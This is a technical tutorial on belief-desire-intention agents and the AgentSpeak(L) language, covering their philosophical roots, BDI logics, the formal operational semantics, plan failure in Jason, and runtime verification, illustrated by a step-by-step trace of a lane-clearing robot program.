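# Verifying and constraining belief-desire-intention agent programs written in AgentSpeak

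## BDI agents and the AgentSpeak(L) language

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions using explicit records of what it currently treats as true (its beliefs), what it is meant to bring about (its desires, or goals), and the courses of action it has already adopted (its intentions). Engineers have built BDI agents for air traffic management, fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, telecommunications networks and simulated air combat, where software has to keep acting while its surroundings change. In 1996, the computer scientist Anand Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language for BDI agents. Most people who write AgentSpeak today run it on Jason, an interpreter written in Java for an extended version of the language.

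AgentSpeak(L) has a formal semantics, a mathematical account of what a program may do at each step. This lets us prove properties of an agent before it runs and identify exactly where a guard could stop an unsafe step while it runs.

### Intention as commitment

The BDI vocabulary comes from the philosophy of action. A common approach in that field explains what people do by their desires and beliefs alone. For example, someone raises an arm because she wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will get her one. The philosopher Michael Bratman thought this left out planning. People decide in advance what they will do, and these intentions are subject to stricter rules than desires. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) points out that a person who knows there is time for only one can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but can't rationally intend to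 do both. Bratman (1987) developed this into a full theory, in which intentions are elements of partial plans.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons why people settle things in advance: they may not have time to deliberate when they need to act, and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. Prior intentions also rule out conflicting options before a person weighs the rest, a role Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility". Suppose someone intends to fly home on Sunday evening and so has to decide how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine would do, but she plans to meet a friend that afternoon, so she compares only the cab and the bus.

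The filter is useful only if intentions persist for a while, so Bratman makes not reconsidering them the default. He accepts the awkward consequence that a reasonable agent will sometimes carry out an intention she would have dropped had she reconsidered it, because reconsidering would have taken more effort than it was worth. However, an agent who comes to believe that the intended act is impossible has to reconsider.

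Philosophers still dispute how much commitment an intention carries. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, argues that the ordinary notion of commitment requires more than Bratman's. A man doodling in a coffee shop for no reason intends to doodle, but almost any reason will make him stop, and a real commitment should survive at least some reasons to do otherwise. In software, someone has to choose how firmly the agent keeps its intentions, and firmer is not always better. A robot that intends to cross a road, for example, should drop that intention when a car arrives.

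In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. One component proposes ways to fill in the agent's adopted plans, and another proposes options when the environment changes. A compatibility filter then discards options that conflict with the adopted plans, unless they trigger an override, a list of conditions important enough to justify reconsidering those plans. An agent whose override is too sensitive deliberates constantly, so its plans no longer save it any deliberation, while one whose override is not sensitive enough misses important changes.

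"Plan" means something different in AgentSpeak than it did for Bratman and his co-authors, which can mislead readers. They reserved the word for what an agent has adopted, and used "recipes" for the procedures in its library that it merely knows how to carry out. In AgentSpeak, a plan is such a recipe, written as a rule in the program text, and an intention is a stack of partly executed plans that the agent has taken up. From here on, "plan" has the AgentSpeak sense.

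### Logics of intention

Logicians first tried to axiomatize Bratman's theory. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) gives a simplified version of the definition. An agent has a persistent goal φ if it prefers that φ eventually hold, believes that φ is false now, and will keep the goal until it believes either that φ holds or that φ never will. It intends φ if it also believes that some action of its own will achieve φ. Intention is thus defined in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising, since Bratman had argued at length against any such reduction.

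Rao and Michael Georgeff, then colleagues at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, kept intention as a primitive. Their *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) adds three operators, BEL, GOAL and INTEND, to a logic of branching time. Each possible world is a tree with a single past and many futures, and its branches represent choices open to the agent. BEL(φ) is true when φ holds in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs, and GOAL and INTEND work the same way over goal worlds and intention worlds. Every belief world must contain a goal world, which is a tree with some branches removed, and every goal world must contain an intention world. Rao and Georgeff deliberately allow extra goal worlds that match no belief world, so that an agent can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that filling always causes pain without intending the pain.

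In this logic a policy of commitment becomes a formula. Here is the one for a *single-minded* agent:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)) ]

"Inevitable" means true on every future path, "optional" means true on at least one, ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". The agent keeps its intention until it believes φ has been achieved or no longer believes φ is possible. A *blindly* committed agent drops its intention only when it believes φ has been achieved. An *open-minded* agent may also drop its intention when φ is no longer among its goals.

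Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to *believe* that it has achieved what it intended, given an axiom that no intention lasts forever. To prove that it has actually done so, they need a further axiom that the agent's beliefs are true, which they concede is hard for real agents to satisfy. Every safety argument about a BDI program faces the same difficulty in moving from what the agent believes to what is true.

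### Systems that ran, and the gap Rao wanted to close

Meanwhile, other work, much of it by the same people, produced running software. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), from the mid-1980s, was one of the first implemented BDI systems, and dMARS succeeded it. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff used air traffic to explain why such a system needs to store beliefs, desires and intentions. It needs beliefs because no single reading shows the whole wind field, and desires because it has many objectives that may conflict. It needs intentions to decide when to reconsider a choice. Under decision theory, the system would choose again after every change, and the world would change again before it finished. An ordinary program would carry out its first choice whatever happened. A stored intention lets the system keep its choice through some changes and reconsider it after others. In OASIS,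 their system for Sydney airport, the agent that sequences arrivals keeps to its landing order until all the aircraft have landed or it no longer believes that the next one can make its assigned time, so a shift in the wind alone does not make it reschedule.

Their paper also gives the loop that such an agent repeats. The interpreter generates options from a queue of events, deliberates over them, updates the intentions, executes an atomic action if one is due, takes in new events, and drops whatever has succeeded or become impossible. This loop cannot run if implemented directly from the logic, because it works on logically closed sets of beliefs and requires proof procedures that are not computable. PRS and dMARS avoid this problem by simplifying the design. Their beliefs are plain facts about the present, without disjunctions or implications. Programmers write the options beforehand as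 plans, each with a triggering condition and a precondition. Intentions are stacks, similar to a programming language's call stack.

The compromise worked well in practice. In its trials, OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once on live radar data. When plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air combat simulator, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day.

It also separated the systems from the theory. A proof about single-minded agents in the 1991 logic established nothing about a particular dMARS program, because no one had shown that the program's stacks and queues satisfied the axioms. The logics were also too expressive to execute. Even when Rao and Georgeff (1998) supplied complete axiom systems and procedures for testing satisfiability in *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, they admitted that it had not been clear how most such formalizations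 could help anyone build an agent.

In 1996 Rao started from the implemented systems rather than from a logic. He reduced the run-time behaviour of PRS and dMARS to a language small enough to define in a few pages, and gave it an operational semantics, which is a set of rules that fix which configuration, or complete state of the agent, may follow which. The attitudes are no longer logical operators but names that an observer can give to parts of the agent's state. The stored facts are beliefs, the goals are desires and the stacks are intentions, and the observer can ask precise questions about all of them. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) still describes BDI from separate philosophical, logical and implementation perspectives, but in AgentSpeak(L) the program that runs can also be the one whose properties are proved.

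### The syntax of AgentSpeak(L)

Rao's example is a robot on a road with four parallel lanes. Cars drive down the lanes, and waste paper appears in them. The robot has to pick up the waste and drop it in a bin in one of the lanes without getting run over.

Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, as in the logic programming language Prolog, and lower-case names are constants, predicates or actions. The language has these building blocks:

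| Element | Form | Example | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | a predicate with its arguments | `location(waste,b)` | there is waste in lane b |
| Achievement goal | `!` before a predicate | `!location(robot,d)` | bring it about that the robot is in lane d |
| Test goal | `?` before a predicate | `?location(bin,Y)` | find out from the beliefs which lane has the bin |
| Triggering event | `+` or `-` before a belief or a goal | `+location(waste,b)` | the agent has just come to believe that there is waste in b |
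| Action | an action name with its arguments | `move(a,b)` | drive from lane a to lane b |

A belief without variables is a base belief, and an agent's base beliefs form its belief base. They are what the agent currently holds true, whether or not they are correct. External events occur when sensing adds or deletes a belief, and internal events occur when a running plan posts a goal.

A plan puts these pieces together:

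```
event : context <- step1; step2; ... stepN.
```

A plan has its triggering event and context (a condition on the agent's beliefs) to the left of the arrow, and its body (a sequence of actions and goals) to the right. A plan is *relevant* if its trigger matches the event being handled, and *applicable* if its context also follows from the belief base. Several plans may be applicable at once, and several events and intentions may be waiting. The language leaves these choices to three selection functions, which the agent's implementer must supply.

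An event matches a plan's trigger if the two unify, meaning that some replacement of their variables makes them identical. That replacement is called their unifier. For example, suppose the event is `+!location(robot,b)`, the arrival of a goal to be in lane b, and a plan has the trigger `+!location(robot,X)`. Replacing X with b makes them identical, so the plan is relevant, with unifier {X/b}, and b replaces X throughout the rest of the plan. The trigger `+location(waste,X)` cannot unify with this event, because `waste` and `robot` are different constants and because the trigger concerns a belief while the event concerns a goal.

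### The lane robot

The program has three plans:

```
(P1)  +location(waste,X) : location(bin,Y) & location(robot,X)
          <- pick(waste);
             !location(robot,Y);
             drop(waste).

(P2)  +!location(robot,X) : location(robot,X)
          <- true.

(P3)  +!location(robot,X) : location(robot,Y) & adjacent(Y,Z)
                            & not (X = Y) & not location(car,Z)
          <- move(Y,Z);
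             !location(robot,X).
```

It starts with six base beliefs:

```
location(robot,a).  location(waste,b).  location(bin,d).
adjacent(a,b).      adjacent(b,c).      adjacent(c,d).
```

P1 handles waste that appears in the robot's lane. The robot picks it up, adopts the goal of being where the bin is, and drops the waste once it has achieved that goal. P2 and P3 handle goals about the robot's position. If the robot is already in the right lane, P2 applies and requires no action. If it is elsewhere, P3 applies, and the robot looks for an adjacent lane without a car, moves there and posts the same goal again. To get from b to d, the robot therefore runs P3 twice and then P2.

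For the goal `!location(robot,b)`, the trigger of P3 binds X to b. The context then binds the other variables using the belief base. Y is a because the robot is in a, and Z is b because b is the only lane listed as adjacent to a. The last condition, `not location(car,b)`, holds because the belief base contains no belief that a car is in b. Interpreters commonly treat `not` as the absence of a belief, so a lane counts as free unless the robot believes a car is in it.

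The adjacency facts in the starting beliefs run only from a towards d, so P3 can never take the robot back. The robot starts in a, and the waste lies in b, so P1 is relevant to a new belief about that waste but not applicable. P1 will run only if another goal has already brought the robot to b when that belief is added.

Rao's description asks that the robot not be in the same lane as a car. Taken literally, no program could guarantee that, since a car may enter the robot's lane at any time and the robot does not control the cars. The requirement used from here on asks only for what the robot can do:

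**The robot never moves into a lane that holds a car, and does not stay in one.**

The requirement is about cars on the road, but P3 checks the robot's beliefs about cars. That condition is the only part of the program that helps meet the requirement, and the robot can still fail in several ways.

### Terms for stating and checking a requirement

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot moving into an occupied lane. Any violation shows in a finite stretch of behaviour, and nothing the robot does later can undo it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the waste reaching the bin. No finite stretch of behaviour can show that this property is violated, because the robot might still deliver the waste later. A robot that never moves satisfies this safety property, so a developer who checks only safety properties can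 approve a useless machine.

The second half, "does not stay in one", can be a liveness or a safety property, depending on how it is made precise. "Leaves eventually" is a liveness property, which a robot could satisfy even if it left only after the car had hit it. "Leaves within two steps" is a safety property, and whoever writes the requirement has to choose the number of steps.

Temporal logic makes such sentences exact. Its formulas are true or false at a moment on a path, a sequence of successive states:

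| Operator | Usual symbols | True now if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| next φ | X φ, ○φ | φ holds at the following moment | next, the robot is in c |
| eventually φ | F φ, ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later moment | eventually, the waste is in the bin |
| always φ | G φ, □φ | φ holds now and at every later moment | always, a lane the robot enters has no car |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every moment before that | the robot waits until lane c is clear |

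Authors define the last of these differently. The usual "until" requires that ψ eventually hold. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic uses a weak "until", which is also true if φ holds forever. Under the weak reading, a robot that waits forever beside a lane that never clears still satisfies the requirement to wait until the lane is clear.

*Model checking* is an automatic search through all the reachable states of a system for a violation of a property. If the search finds one, it returns the path to the violation, which a developer can replay as a test. The search is difficult because there are so many states. Four positions for the robot, sixteen combinations of occupied and empty lanes and five places for one piece of waste (four lanes and the robot's gripper) make 320 states, without counting anything inside the agent. Adding a fifth lane raises the total to 960. Cassar (2018), in *Developing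 Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, gives this state explosion as the reason for checking some properties only once the system is running.

*Runtime verification* does that passively. A monitor receives the system's events, compares them with the property and reports any violation. It examines only the current execution. *Runtime enforcement* puts the monitor between the system and its surroundings, where it can suppress an action or insert one of its own before the violation occurs. Cassar requires an enforcer to always secure the property and to leave a well-behaved system alone. Suppression is enough for the robot's first duty, since the enforcer need only block `move(b,c)` while a car is in c. The second duty needs insertion, because a robot standing in front of a car has to be made to move.

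## Stepping through a program with the formal semantics

Whether the robot ever drives into an occupied lane depends on what the interpreter does between receiving a goal and sending a move to the wheels. Rao's 1996 paper describes an agent as a tuple of eight parts:

⟨E, B, P, I, A, S_E, S_O, S_I⟩

E is the set of events waiting to be handled, B the belief base, P the plans, I the intentions and A the actions. The other three are the selection functions. S_E picks an event from E, S_O picks one of the applicable plans, and S_I picks the intention to work on next. Vidensky, Zboril and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operational Semantic of an AgentSpeak(L) Interpreter Using Late Bindings* that leaving these functions unspecified makes the language nondeterministic, so the same program in the same environment can behave in more than one way.

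Rao's definition was also incomplete. D'Inverno and Luck (1998), in *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)*, rewrote the language as a strongly typed model in the specification notation Z, and report that doing so revealed omissions. At least one omission remained after their work. Rao's syntax lets a plan begin with the deletion of a goal, such as `-!location(robot,b)`, but according to Bordini and Hübner (2010), in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, neither Rao nor d'Inverno and Luck explained what such an event means.

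*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) gives a fuller set of rules that covers the whole reasoning cycle, including messages between agents. The developers of Jason worked closely from a semantics of this kind when they began the interpreter.

### What a configuration holds

In these rules, a configuration is a tuple ⟨ag, C, M, T, s⟩:

| Part | Components | What they hold |
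|---|---|---|
| ag, the agent program | bs, ps | the belief base and the plan library |
| C, the circumstance | I, E, A | intentions, events, and actions for the effectors to carry out |
| M, the mail | In, Out, SI | messages received, messages to send, and intentions waiting for a reply |
| T, temporary information | R, Ap, ι, ε, ρ | the relevant plans, the applicable plans, and the intention, event and plan now under consideration |
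| s, the step | | the agent's place in the reasoning cycle |

A subscript denotes a component, so C_E is the event set and T_ρ is the plan the agent has just chosen. An intention is a stack of plans, and i[p] is the intention i with plan p on top. An event is a pair ⟨te, i⟩ of a triggering event and the intention that produced it. An external event does not come from an intention, so its second member is the empty intention, ⊤.

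The label s takes nine values:

1. ProcMsg: process a message from the inbox.
2. SelEv: select an event.
3. RelPl: find the relevant plans.
4. ApplPl: find which of them are applicable.
5. SelAppl: select one applicable plan.
6. AddIM: add that plan, the "intended means", to the intentions.
7. SelInt: select an intention.
8. ExecInt: execute one formula of it.
9. ClrInt: clear away whatever has finished.

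The agent does not always visit all nine. With no events to handle, for example, it goes straight from SelEv to SelInt.

### The transition rules

Here is the first rule for selecting an event, written out in full:

```
               S_E(C_E) = ⟨te, i⟩
------------------------------------------------
⟨ag, C, M, T, SelEv⟩  →  ⟨ag, C', M, T', RelPl⟩

where   C'_E = C_E \ {⟨te, i⟩}
        T'_ε = ⟨te, i⟩
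```

If the condition above the line holds, the agent may move from the configuration on the left of the arrow to the one on the right. Primes mark new values, and anything not listed in the "where" part stays the same. This rule removes the chosen event from the event set, records it in T and moves on to RelPl. The table summarizes the other rules, which have the same form, and its last column shows the next step.

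| Rule | Condition | Change | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelEv1 | S_E(C_E) = ⟨te, i⟩ | C_E loses ⟨te, i⟩; T_ε = ⟨te, i⟩ | RelPl |
| SelEv2 | C_E is empty | none | SelInt |
| Rel1 | RelPlans(ag_ps, te) is not empty | T_R = RelPlans(ag_ps, te) | ApplPl |
| Rel2 | RelPlans(ag_ps, te) is empty | none | SelEv |
| Appl1 | AppPlans(ag_bs, T_R) is not empty | T_Ap = AppPlans(ag_bs, T_R) | SelAppl |
| Appl2 | AppPlans(ag_bs, T_R) is empty | none | SelInt |
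| SelAppl | S_Ap(T_Ap) = (p, θ) | T_ρ = (p, θ) | AddIM |
| ExtEv | T_ε = ⟨te, ⊤⟩ and T_ρ = (p, θ) | C_I gains the new intention [pθ] | SelInt |
| IntEv | T_ε = ⟨te, i⟩ and T_ρ = (p, θ) | C_I gains i[pθ] | SelInt |
| SelInt1 | S_I(C_I) = i | T_ι = i | ExecInt |
| SelInt2 | C_I is empty | none | ProcMsg |
| Action | T_ι = i[head ← a; h] | C_A gains a; i[head ← h] replaces T_ι in C_I | ClrInt |
| AchvGl | T_ι = i[head ← !at; h] | C_E gains ⟨+!at, T_ι⟩; C_I loses T_ι | ProcMsg |
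| TestGl1 | T_ι = i[head ← ?at; h], and the beliefs answer ?at with some θ | i[(head ← h)θ] replaces T_ι in C_I | ClrInt |
| TestGl2 | T_ι = i[head ← ?at; h], and the beliefs do not answer ?at | C_E gains ⟨+?at, T_ι⟩; C_I loses T_ι | ClrInt |
| ClrInt1 | some intention is a single plan with an empty body | C_I loses that intention | ProcMsg |
| ClrInt2 | some intention has a plan with an empty body on top of another plan | the top plan goes, and so does the goal it achieved in the plan below | ClrInt |
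| ClrInt3 | no plan on top of an intention has an empty body | none | ProcMsg |

S_Ap is another name for Rao's S_O. In the rows for ExecInt, *a* is an action, *at* is a predicate and *h* is the rest of the plan's body. Similar rules let a plan add or delete beliefs as it runs.

Two functions decide which plans the agent considers:

```
RelPlans(ps, te) = { (p, θ)      : p ∈ ps, and θ unifies p's trigger with te }
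AppPlans(bs, R)  = { (p, θ'∘θ)   : (p, θ) ∈ R, and bs ⊨ Ctxt(p)θθ' }
```

Both return pairs of a plan and a substitution, because a single plan can be applicable in several ways. The symbol ⊨ stands for a limited kind of logical consequence. A predicate follows from the belief base if it unifies with some belief there, and `not` before a predicate holds if the predicate does not follow. The interpreter has to evaluate the comparison in P3, `not (X = Y)`, directly, because equality is not a belief. If it searched the belief base for `b = b`, it would find nothing, and `not (b = b)` would wrongly hold.

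Rel2 applies when no plan is relevant to the event, and the agent then looks for another event in the same cycle. If some plans are relevant but none is applicable, Appl2 applies instead, and the agent stops handling events for that cycle and moves on to its intentions. Under either rule, the agent loses the event permanently. If the event was a subgoal, the agent also loses the intention that posted it, because the event holds the only copy of that intention.

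When the next formula in a plan is a goal, the agent can't execute the rest of the plan until it has achieved that goal. AchvGl suspends the intention by moving the whole intention from C_I into a new event in C_E. S_I selects only from C_I, so the intention can't run while it is in C_E. Once the agent has found a plan for the goal, IntEv puts the intention back in C_I with the new plan on top. The goal stays at the front of the lower plan until ClrInt2 removes it, so the rest of that plan can use values found while achieving the goal.

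A test goal usually takes fewer steps than an achievement goal. If the robot executes `?location(bin,Y)` and believes that the bin is in d, TestGl1 binds Y to d and the plan continues. If the robot has no such belief, TestGl2 posts an event, just as an achievement goal does. A plan with the trigger `+?location(bin,Y)` could then, for instance, ask another agent where the bin is.

The agent executes only one formula per cycle, and S_I selects an intention again in each cycle. Two intentions can therefore interleave, and each can change beliefs that the other relies on. In Jason, a programmer can mark a plan as atomic, so that once the interpreter selects it, no other intention runs until it finishes.

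### The lane robot moves from a to b

Suppose the robot is in lane a with the six starting beliefs, there are no cars, and an operator asks it to go to lane b. In the semantics of Vieira and colleagues, a goal from outside arrives as a message of type Achieve, so the inbox starts with one. Below, g is short for `location(robot,b)` and θ for the substitution {X/b, Y/a, Z/b}. The notation [P3: move(a,b); !g] is an intention containing one copy of P3, with its remaining formulas listed after the colon. Each line of the table is a configuration, showing only the parts that have changed. T keeps its old values until a rule overwrites them.

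| Line | Rule | What changed | Now at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | M_In = {⟨m1, operator, Achieve, g⟩} | ProcMsg |
| 1 | Achieve | M_In = {}; C_E = {⟨+!g, ⊤⟩} | SelEv |
| 2 | SelEv1 | C_E = {}; T_ε = ⟨+!g, ⊤⟩ | RelPl |
| 3 | Rel1 | T_R = {(P2, {X/b}), (P3, {X/b})} | ApplPl |
| 4 | Appl1 | T_Ap = {(P3, θ)} | SelAppl |
| 5 | SelAppl | T_ρ = (P3, θ) | AddIM |
| 6 | ExtEv | C_I = {[P3: move(a,b); !g]} | SelInt |
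| 7 | SelInt1 | T_ι = [P3: move(a,b); !g] | ExecInt |
| 8 | Action | C_A = {move(a,b)}; C_I = {[P3: !g]} | ClrInt |
| 9 | ClrInt3 | nothing | ProcMsg |

On line 3 both P2 and P3 are relevant, since both have the trigger `+!location(robot,X)`. Line 4 eliminates P2 because the robot does not yet believe it is in b, so only P3 remains. The agent checks its beliefs about cars only on line 4 of this cycle, and no rule repeats the check before the agent issues the move on line 8.

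Next, outside the interpreter, the wheels carry out `move(a,b)`, the sensors register the new position, and the agent's belief revision function updates the belief base and posts an event for each change.

| Line | Rule | What changed | Now at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | effectors and belief revision | C_A = {}; in ag_bs, location(robot,b) replaces location(robot,a); C_E = {⟨-location(robot,a), ⊤⟩, ⟨+location(robot,b), ⊤⟩} | ProcMsg |
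| 11 | NoMsg | nothing | SelEv |
| 12 | SelEv1 | C_E = {⟨+location(robot,b), ⊤⟩}; T_ε = ⟨-location(robot,a), ⊤⟩ | RelPl |
| 13 | Rel2 | nothing | SelEv |
| 14 | SelEv1 | C_E = {}; T_ε = ⟨+location(robot,b), ⊤⟩ | RelPl |
| 15 | Rel2 | nothing | SelEv |
| 16 | SelEv2 | nothing | SelInt |
| 17 | SelInt1 | T_ι = [P3: !g] | ExecInt |
| 18 | AchvGl | C_E = {⟨+!g, [P3: !g]⟩}; C_I = {} | ProcMsg |

No plan reacts to beliefs about the robot's own position, so Rel2 discards both belief events. In line 18, the agent's only intention is suspended, so C_I is empty and the intention is inside an event.

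| Line | Rule | What changed | Now at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | NoMsg | nothing | SelEv |
| 20 | SelEv1 | C_E = {}; T_ε = ⟨+!g, [P3: !g]⟩ | RelPl |
| 21 | Rel1 | T_R = {(P2, {X/b}), (P3, {X/b})} | ApplPl |
| 22 | Appl1 | T_Ap = {(P2, {X/b})} | SelAppl |
| 23 | SelAppl | T_ρ = (P2, {X/b}) | AddIM |
| 24 | IntEv | C_I = {[P3: !g][P2: ⊤]} | SelInt |
| 25 | SelInt1 | T_ι = [P3: !g][P2: ⊤] | ExecInt |
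| 26 | Skip | nothing | ClrInt |
| 27 | ClrInt2 | C_I = {[P3: ⊤]} | ClrInt |
| 28 | ClrInt1 | C_I = {} | ProcMsg |

This time the robot believes it is in b, so P2 is applicable and P3 isn't. Rao names P1 at this last step in his walkthrough of the example. That must be a slip, because only a new belief about waste triggers P1, and the event here is a goal about the robot.

The rule on line 26, Skip, is not in the published semantics. P2 has an empty body, and each of the ExecInt rules that Vieira and colleagues give requires at least one formula to execute, so their rules, read literally, leave the agent stuck on line 25. Their example of two agents reaching a shared belief ends with a plan whose body is `true`, so they evidently meant such plans to work. Skip fixes the problem by passing an empty body straight to ClrInt. An interpreter may well do this without an explicit rule, but someone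 who enters the rules into a proof assistant will find that one is missing.

The robot has performed one action in three reasoning cycles, and the derivation has 28 transitions, including the one outside the interpreter. A requirement that the robot leave a lane "within two steps" must therefore specify whether a step is an action, a cycle or a transition, and "next" in a temporal formula has the same ambiguity. A trip from a to d would take seven cycles if the sensors registered each move in time, two for each move and one for P2. By the end, the stack would hold three copies of P3 with P2 on top.

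At line 28 the robot is in the same lane as the waste, but it has no events or intentions, so it will do nothing more unless a new event occurs. The event `+location(waste,b)` would trigger P1, but it never occurred because the belief about the waste was there from the start and the initial configuration has an empty event set.

### Messages, and which of them to accept

The Achieve message on line 0 is one of nine types that an agent can receive. At ProcMsg, a further selection function, S_M, picks a message from the inbox. The agent then applies a test called SocAcc ("socially acceptable") to the sender, the type of message and its content. If the test fails, the agent deletes the message and does nothing else with it. If the test succeeds, the effect depends on the type:

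| Message | Effect on the receiver |
|---|---|
| Tell | adds the beliefs, marked with the sender's name, and posts an event for each |
| Untell | removes the sender's name from the beliefs, and removes any belief left without a source |
| Achieve | posts the goal as an external event |
| Unachieve | posts the deletion of the goal as an external event |
| TellHow | adds plans to the plan library |
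| UntellHow | removes plans from the plan library |
| AskIf | replies whether the receiver holds a belief |
| AskAll | replies with every belief that matches |
| AskHow | replies with the relevant plans for an event |

Earlier semantics for agent messages defined a Tell by the mental states of both agents. In one of them, the sender must believe the content and know that the receiver wants to know that the sender believes it. No one could check whether a given piece of software complied, because there was no definition of what it meant for that software to believe something. In the AgentSpeak semantics, a belief is an entry in ag_bs, so anyone with access to the agent's state can look it up.

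The marks on a belief record its sources: another agent's name, `percept` for the sensors, or `self` for notes that the agent makes while running a plan. If a roadside camera tells the robot that a car is in b, the robot adds `location(car,b)[camera]`. P3 doesn't specify a source, so a report from any source is enough to block the move. If the robot also sees the car, the belief carries both marks, and a later Untell from the camera removes only the camera's mark. If P3 instead used `not location(car,Z)[percept]`, the robot would check only for cars it had seen itself.

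The semantics leaves the definition of SocAcc to the programmer. Vieira and colleagues suggest that for a Tell it should depend on whether the sender is a good source of information, and for an Achieve on whether the sender has authority over the receiver. In their example, firefighting robots take orders according to rank. TellHow affects verification most, because it changes the program. A proof about P1, P2 and P3 no longer covers the robot once it accepts a fourth plan from another agent. The published rules don't record who supplied a plan, although Jason does. The simplest way to keep the proof valid is to have SocAcc refuse every TellHow and UntellHow.

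When an agent asks another agent a question, it suspends the intention that produced the question. The intention waits in M_SI until a reply with the same message identifier arrives, then returns to C_I. If the other agent has crashed, the intention may wait forever while the asking agent's other intentions continue. Vieira and colleagues leave it to the surrounding infrastructure to detect this and signal a failure.

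### Choices the rules leave open

The later semantics also leaves Rao's selection functions unspecified. Vieira and colleagues assume little about them except that the programmer fixes them at design time. To prove that two agents will eventually share a belief, they also have to assume that selection is fair, meaning that the agent eventually selects every event and every intention. Vidensky and colleagues list several of the many proposed ways to define these functions, including priorities among plans and a Monte Carlo tree search that chooses intentions to avoid conflicts between concurrent plans. A programmer who changes a selection function has to re-prove any property that was proved only for the old one, but not properties that hold for every possible selection function.

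S_Ap also chooses between substitutions for a single plan. In the lane robot's program, the adjacency facts run only towards d, so P3 never has more than one way to bind Z. If they ran both ways, a robot in b on its way to d would have two entries in T_Ap, one with Z bound to a and the other to c. A selection function that always took the first entry could move the robot back and forth between a and b forever without breaking the rule about cars.

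Vidensky and colleagues object to making this choice so early, since a substitution that suits the agent at one step may not suit it at the next. With "late bindings", their interpreter stores the whole set of possible substitutions with the plan, narrows the set as the plan runs, and commits to one only when it has to. A robot built this way would keep both a and c as options until it had to move. However, their definition of an applicable plan covers only conditions that match beliefs, not negated conditions, so it would have to be extended to handle P3's `not location(car,Z)`.

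The rules don't cover belief revision. Vieira and colleagues assign it to the overall architecture and say only that it updates the belief base and posts the matching events. They don't say how it resolves conflicting readings, or whether it must remove `location(robot,a)` when it adds `location(robot,b)`. The nine steps also don't include a sensing step. In the derivation above, as in Vieira and colleagues' worked example, new percepts arrive between two cycles, but the rules don't require this.

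### Plan failure and action feedback in Jason

Vieira and colleagues left out how plan failure is handled, for clarity. Bordini and Hübner added this for Jason, which also gave goal deletion a meaning. When the agent can't achieve a goal g, it posts the event `-!g`, and a plan with that trigger can clean up or try again. If there is no such plan, the agent drops the whole intention. AgentSpeak plans act on the world as they run, so an agent can't simply undo its steps and try the next alternative, as a Prolog program can, and may have to act again to reverse what it did.

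They start by changing Appl2. If a goal has relevant plans but no applicable ones, the agent now posts the deletion of that goal, together with the intention that was waiting for it. Suppose a car is in b when the operator's request arrives. Under the earlier rules the request vanishes. Under the new ones the robot posts `-!location(robot,b)`, and the programmer can add a plan for it:

```
-!location(robot,X) : true <- !location(robot,X).
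```

The robot then keeps trying until the lane clears. Under the rules as printed, each failed attempt leaves another plan on the stack, so the intention grows until the car moves.

When no plan is applicable to an event that isn't a goal, the new Appl2 puts the event back in the event set. Suppose waste appears in b while the lane robot is in a, and the operator then sends the robot to b. If the agent selects the waste event first, P1 is relevant but not applicable. Under the 2007 rules the agent discards the event, so the robot ignores the waste when it later arrives in b. Under the 2010 rules the event goes back in the set, and the agent can handle it with P1 once the robot is in b. But this also makes the robot depend on a fair S_E. If S_E always selected the waste event, the agent would put it back in every cycle and never get to the operator's request.

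Bordini and Hübner also let actions fail. In the earlier rules, Action passes the move to the effectors and leaves the intention in C_I, so the agent may go on to the next formula before the robot has moved. This caused no problem in the derivation because the new position reached the belief base before line 22, where the agent checks for the second time which plans are applicable to `!location(robot,b)`. If it had arrived later, the agent would still have believed the robot was in a, P3 would have been applicable again, and the agent would have ordered the same move twice.

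In the Jason semantics, C_A holds pairs of an action and the intention that requested it, and the intention waits there for the result. A new step, ProcAct, comes between ExecInt and ClrInt. In this step, the agent applies the rule ExecAct to each result that has arrived, then ExecDone when none are left. If an action succeeded, its intention returns to C_I without that action. If it failed and the plan was for a goal, the agent posts the deletion of that goal. If it failed and the plan had any other trigger, the agent drops the whole intention. So when something blocks `move(a,b)`, a recovery plan for `-!location(robot,b)` can take over, but when `pick(waste)` fails in P1, no plan can, because P1 responds to a belief. The double move is still possible despite the wait, because the rules don't require the new position to reach the belief base before the report that the action succeeded.

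Vidensky and colleagues handle failure differently again. In their semantics, when the only plan in an intention fails, the agent removes the intention and puts the original event back in the queue. When a plan for a subgoal fails, the agent removes only that plan, and the plan below it still contains the goal. Both designs make the agent try again by default, whereas a Jason agent tries again only if the programmer has written a plan to do so.

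Jason also has built-in actions that change the agent's own intentions, and Bordini and Hübner define several. They count a goal as intended if the agent has adopted a plan for it, even when the intention is suspended, and as desired if it is intended or still waiting as an event. Suppose the robot, following P1, has picked up the waste and is driving towards d. The action `.drop_desire(location(robot,d))` removes every intention that contains this goal, including the one running P1, so the robot keeps holding the waste. The action `.succeed_goal(location(robot,d))` instead treats the goal as achieved, so P1 continues with `drop(waste)` in whatever lane the robot is in.

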